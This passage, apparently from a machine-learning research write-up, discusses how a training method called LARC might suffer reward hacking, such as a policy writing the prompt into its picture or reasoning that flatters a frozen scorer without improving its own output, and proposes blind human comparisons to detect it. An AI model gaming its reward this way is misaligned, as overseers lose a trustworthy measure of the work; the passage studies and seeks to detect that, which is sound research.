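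The main experiments on LARC don't test for reward hacking either, although its frozen scorer and target pictures make it less likely that the policy will write the prompt into the picture. LARC rewards the reasoning, never a picture the policy has drawn, so the more likely failure is reasoning that improves the frozen copy's predictions without improving the policy's own pictures. Both methods could be tested by having people compare pictures from early and late in training, without knowing which are which, to see whether their preference for the pictures rises with the reward.
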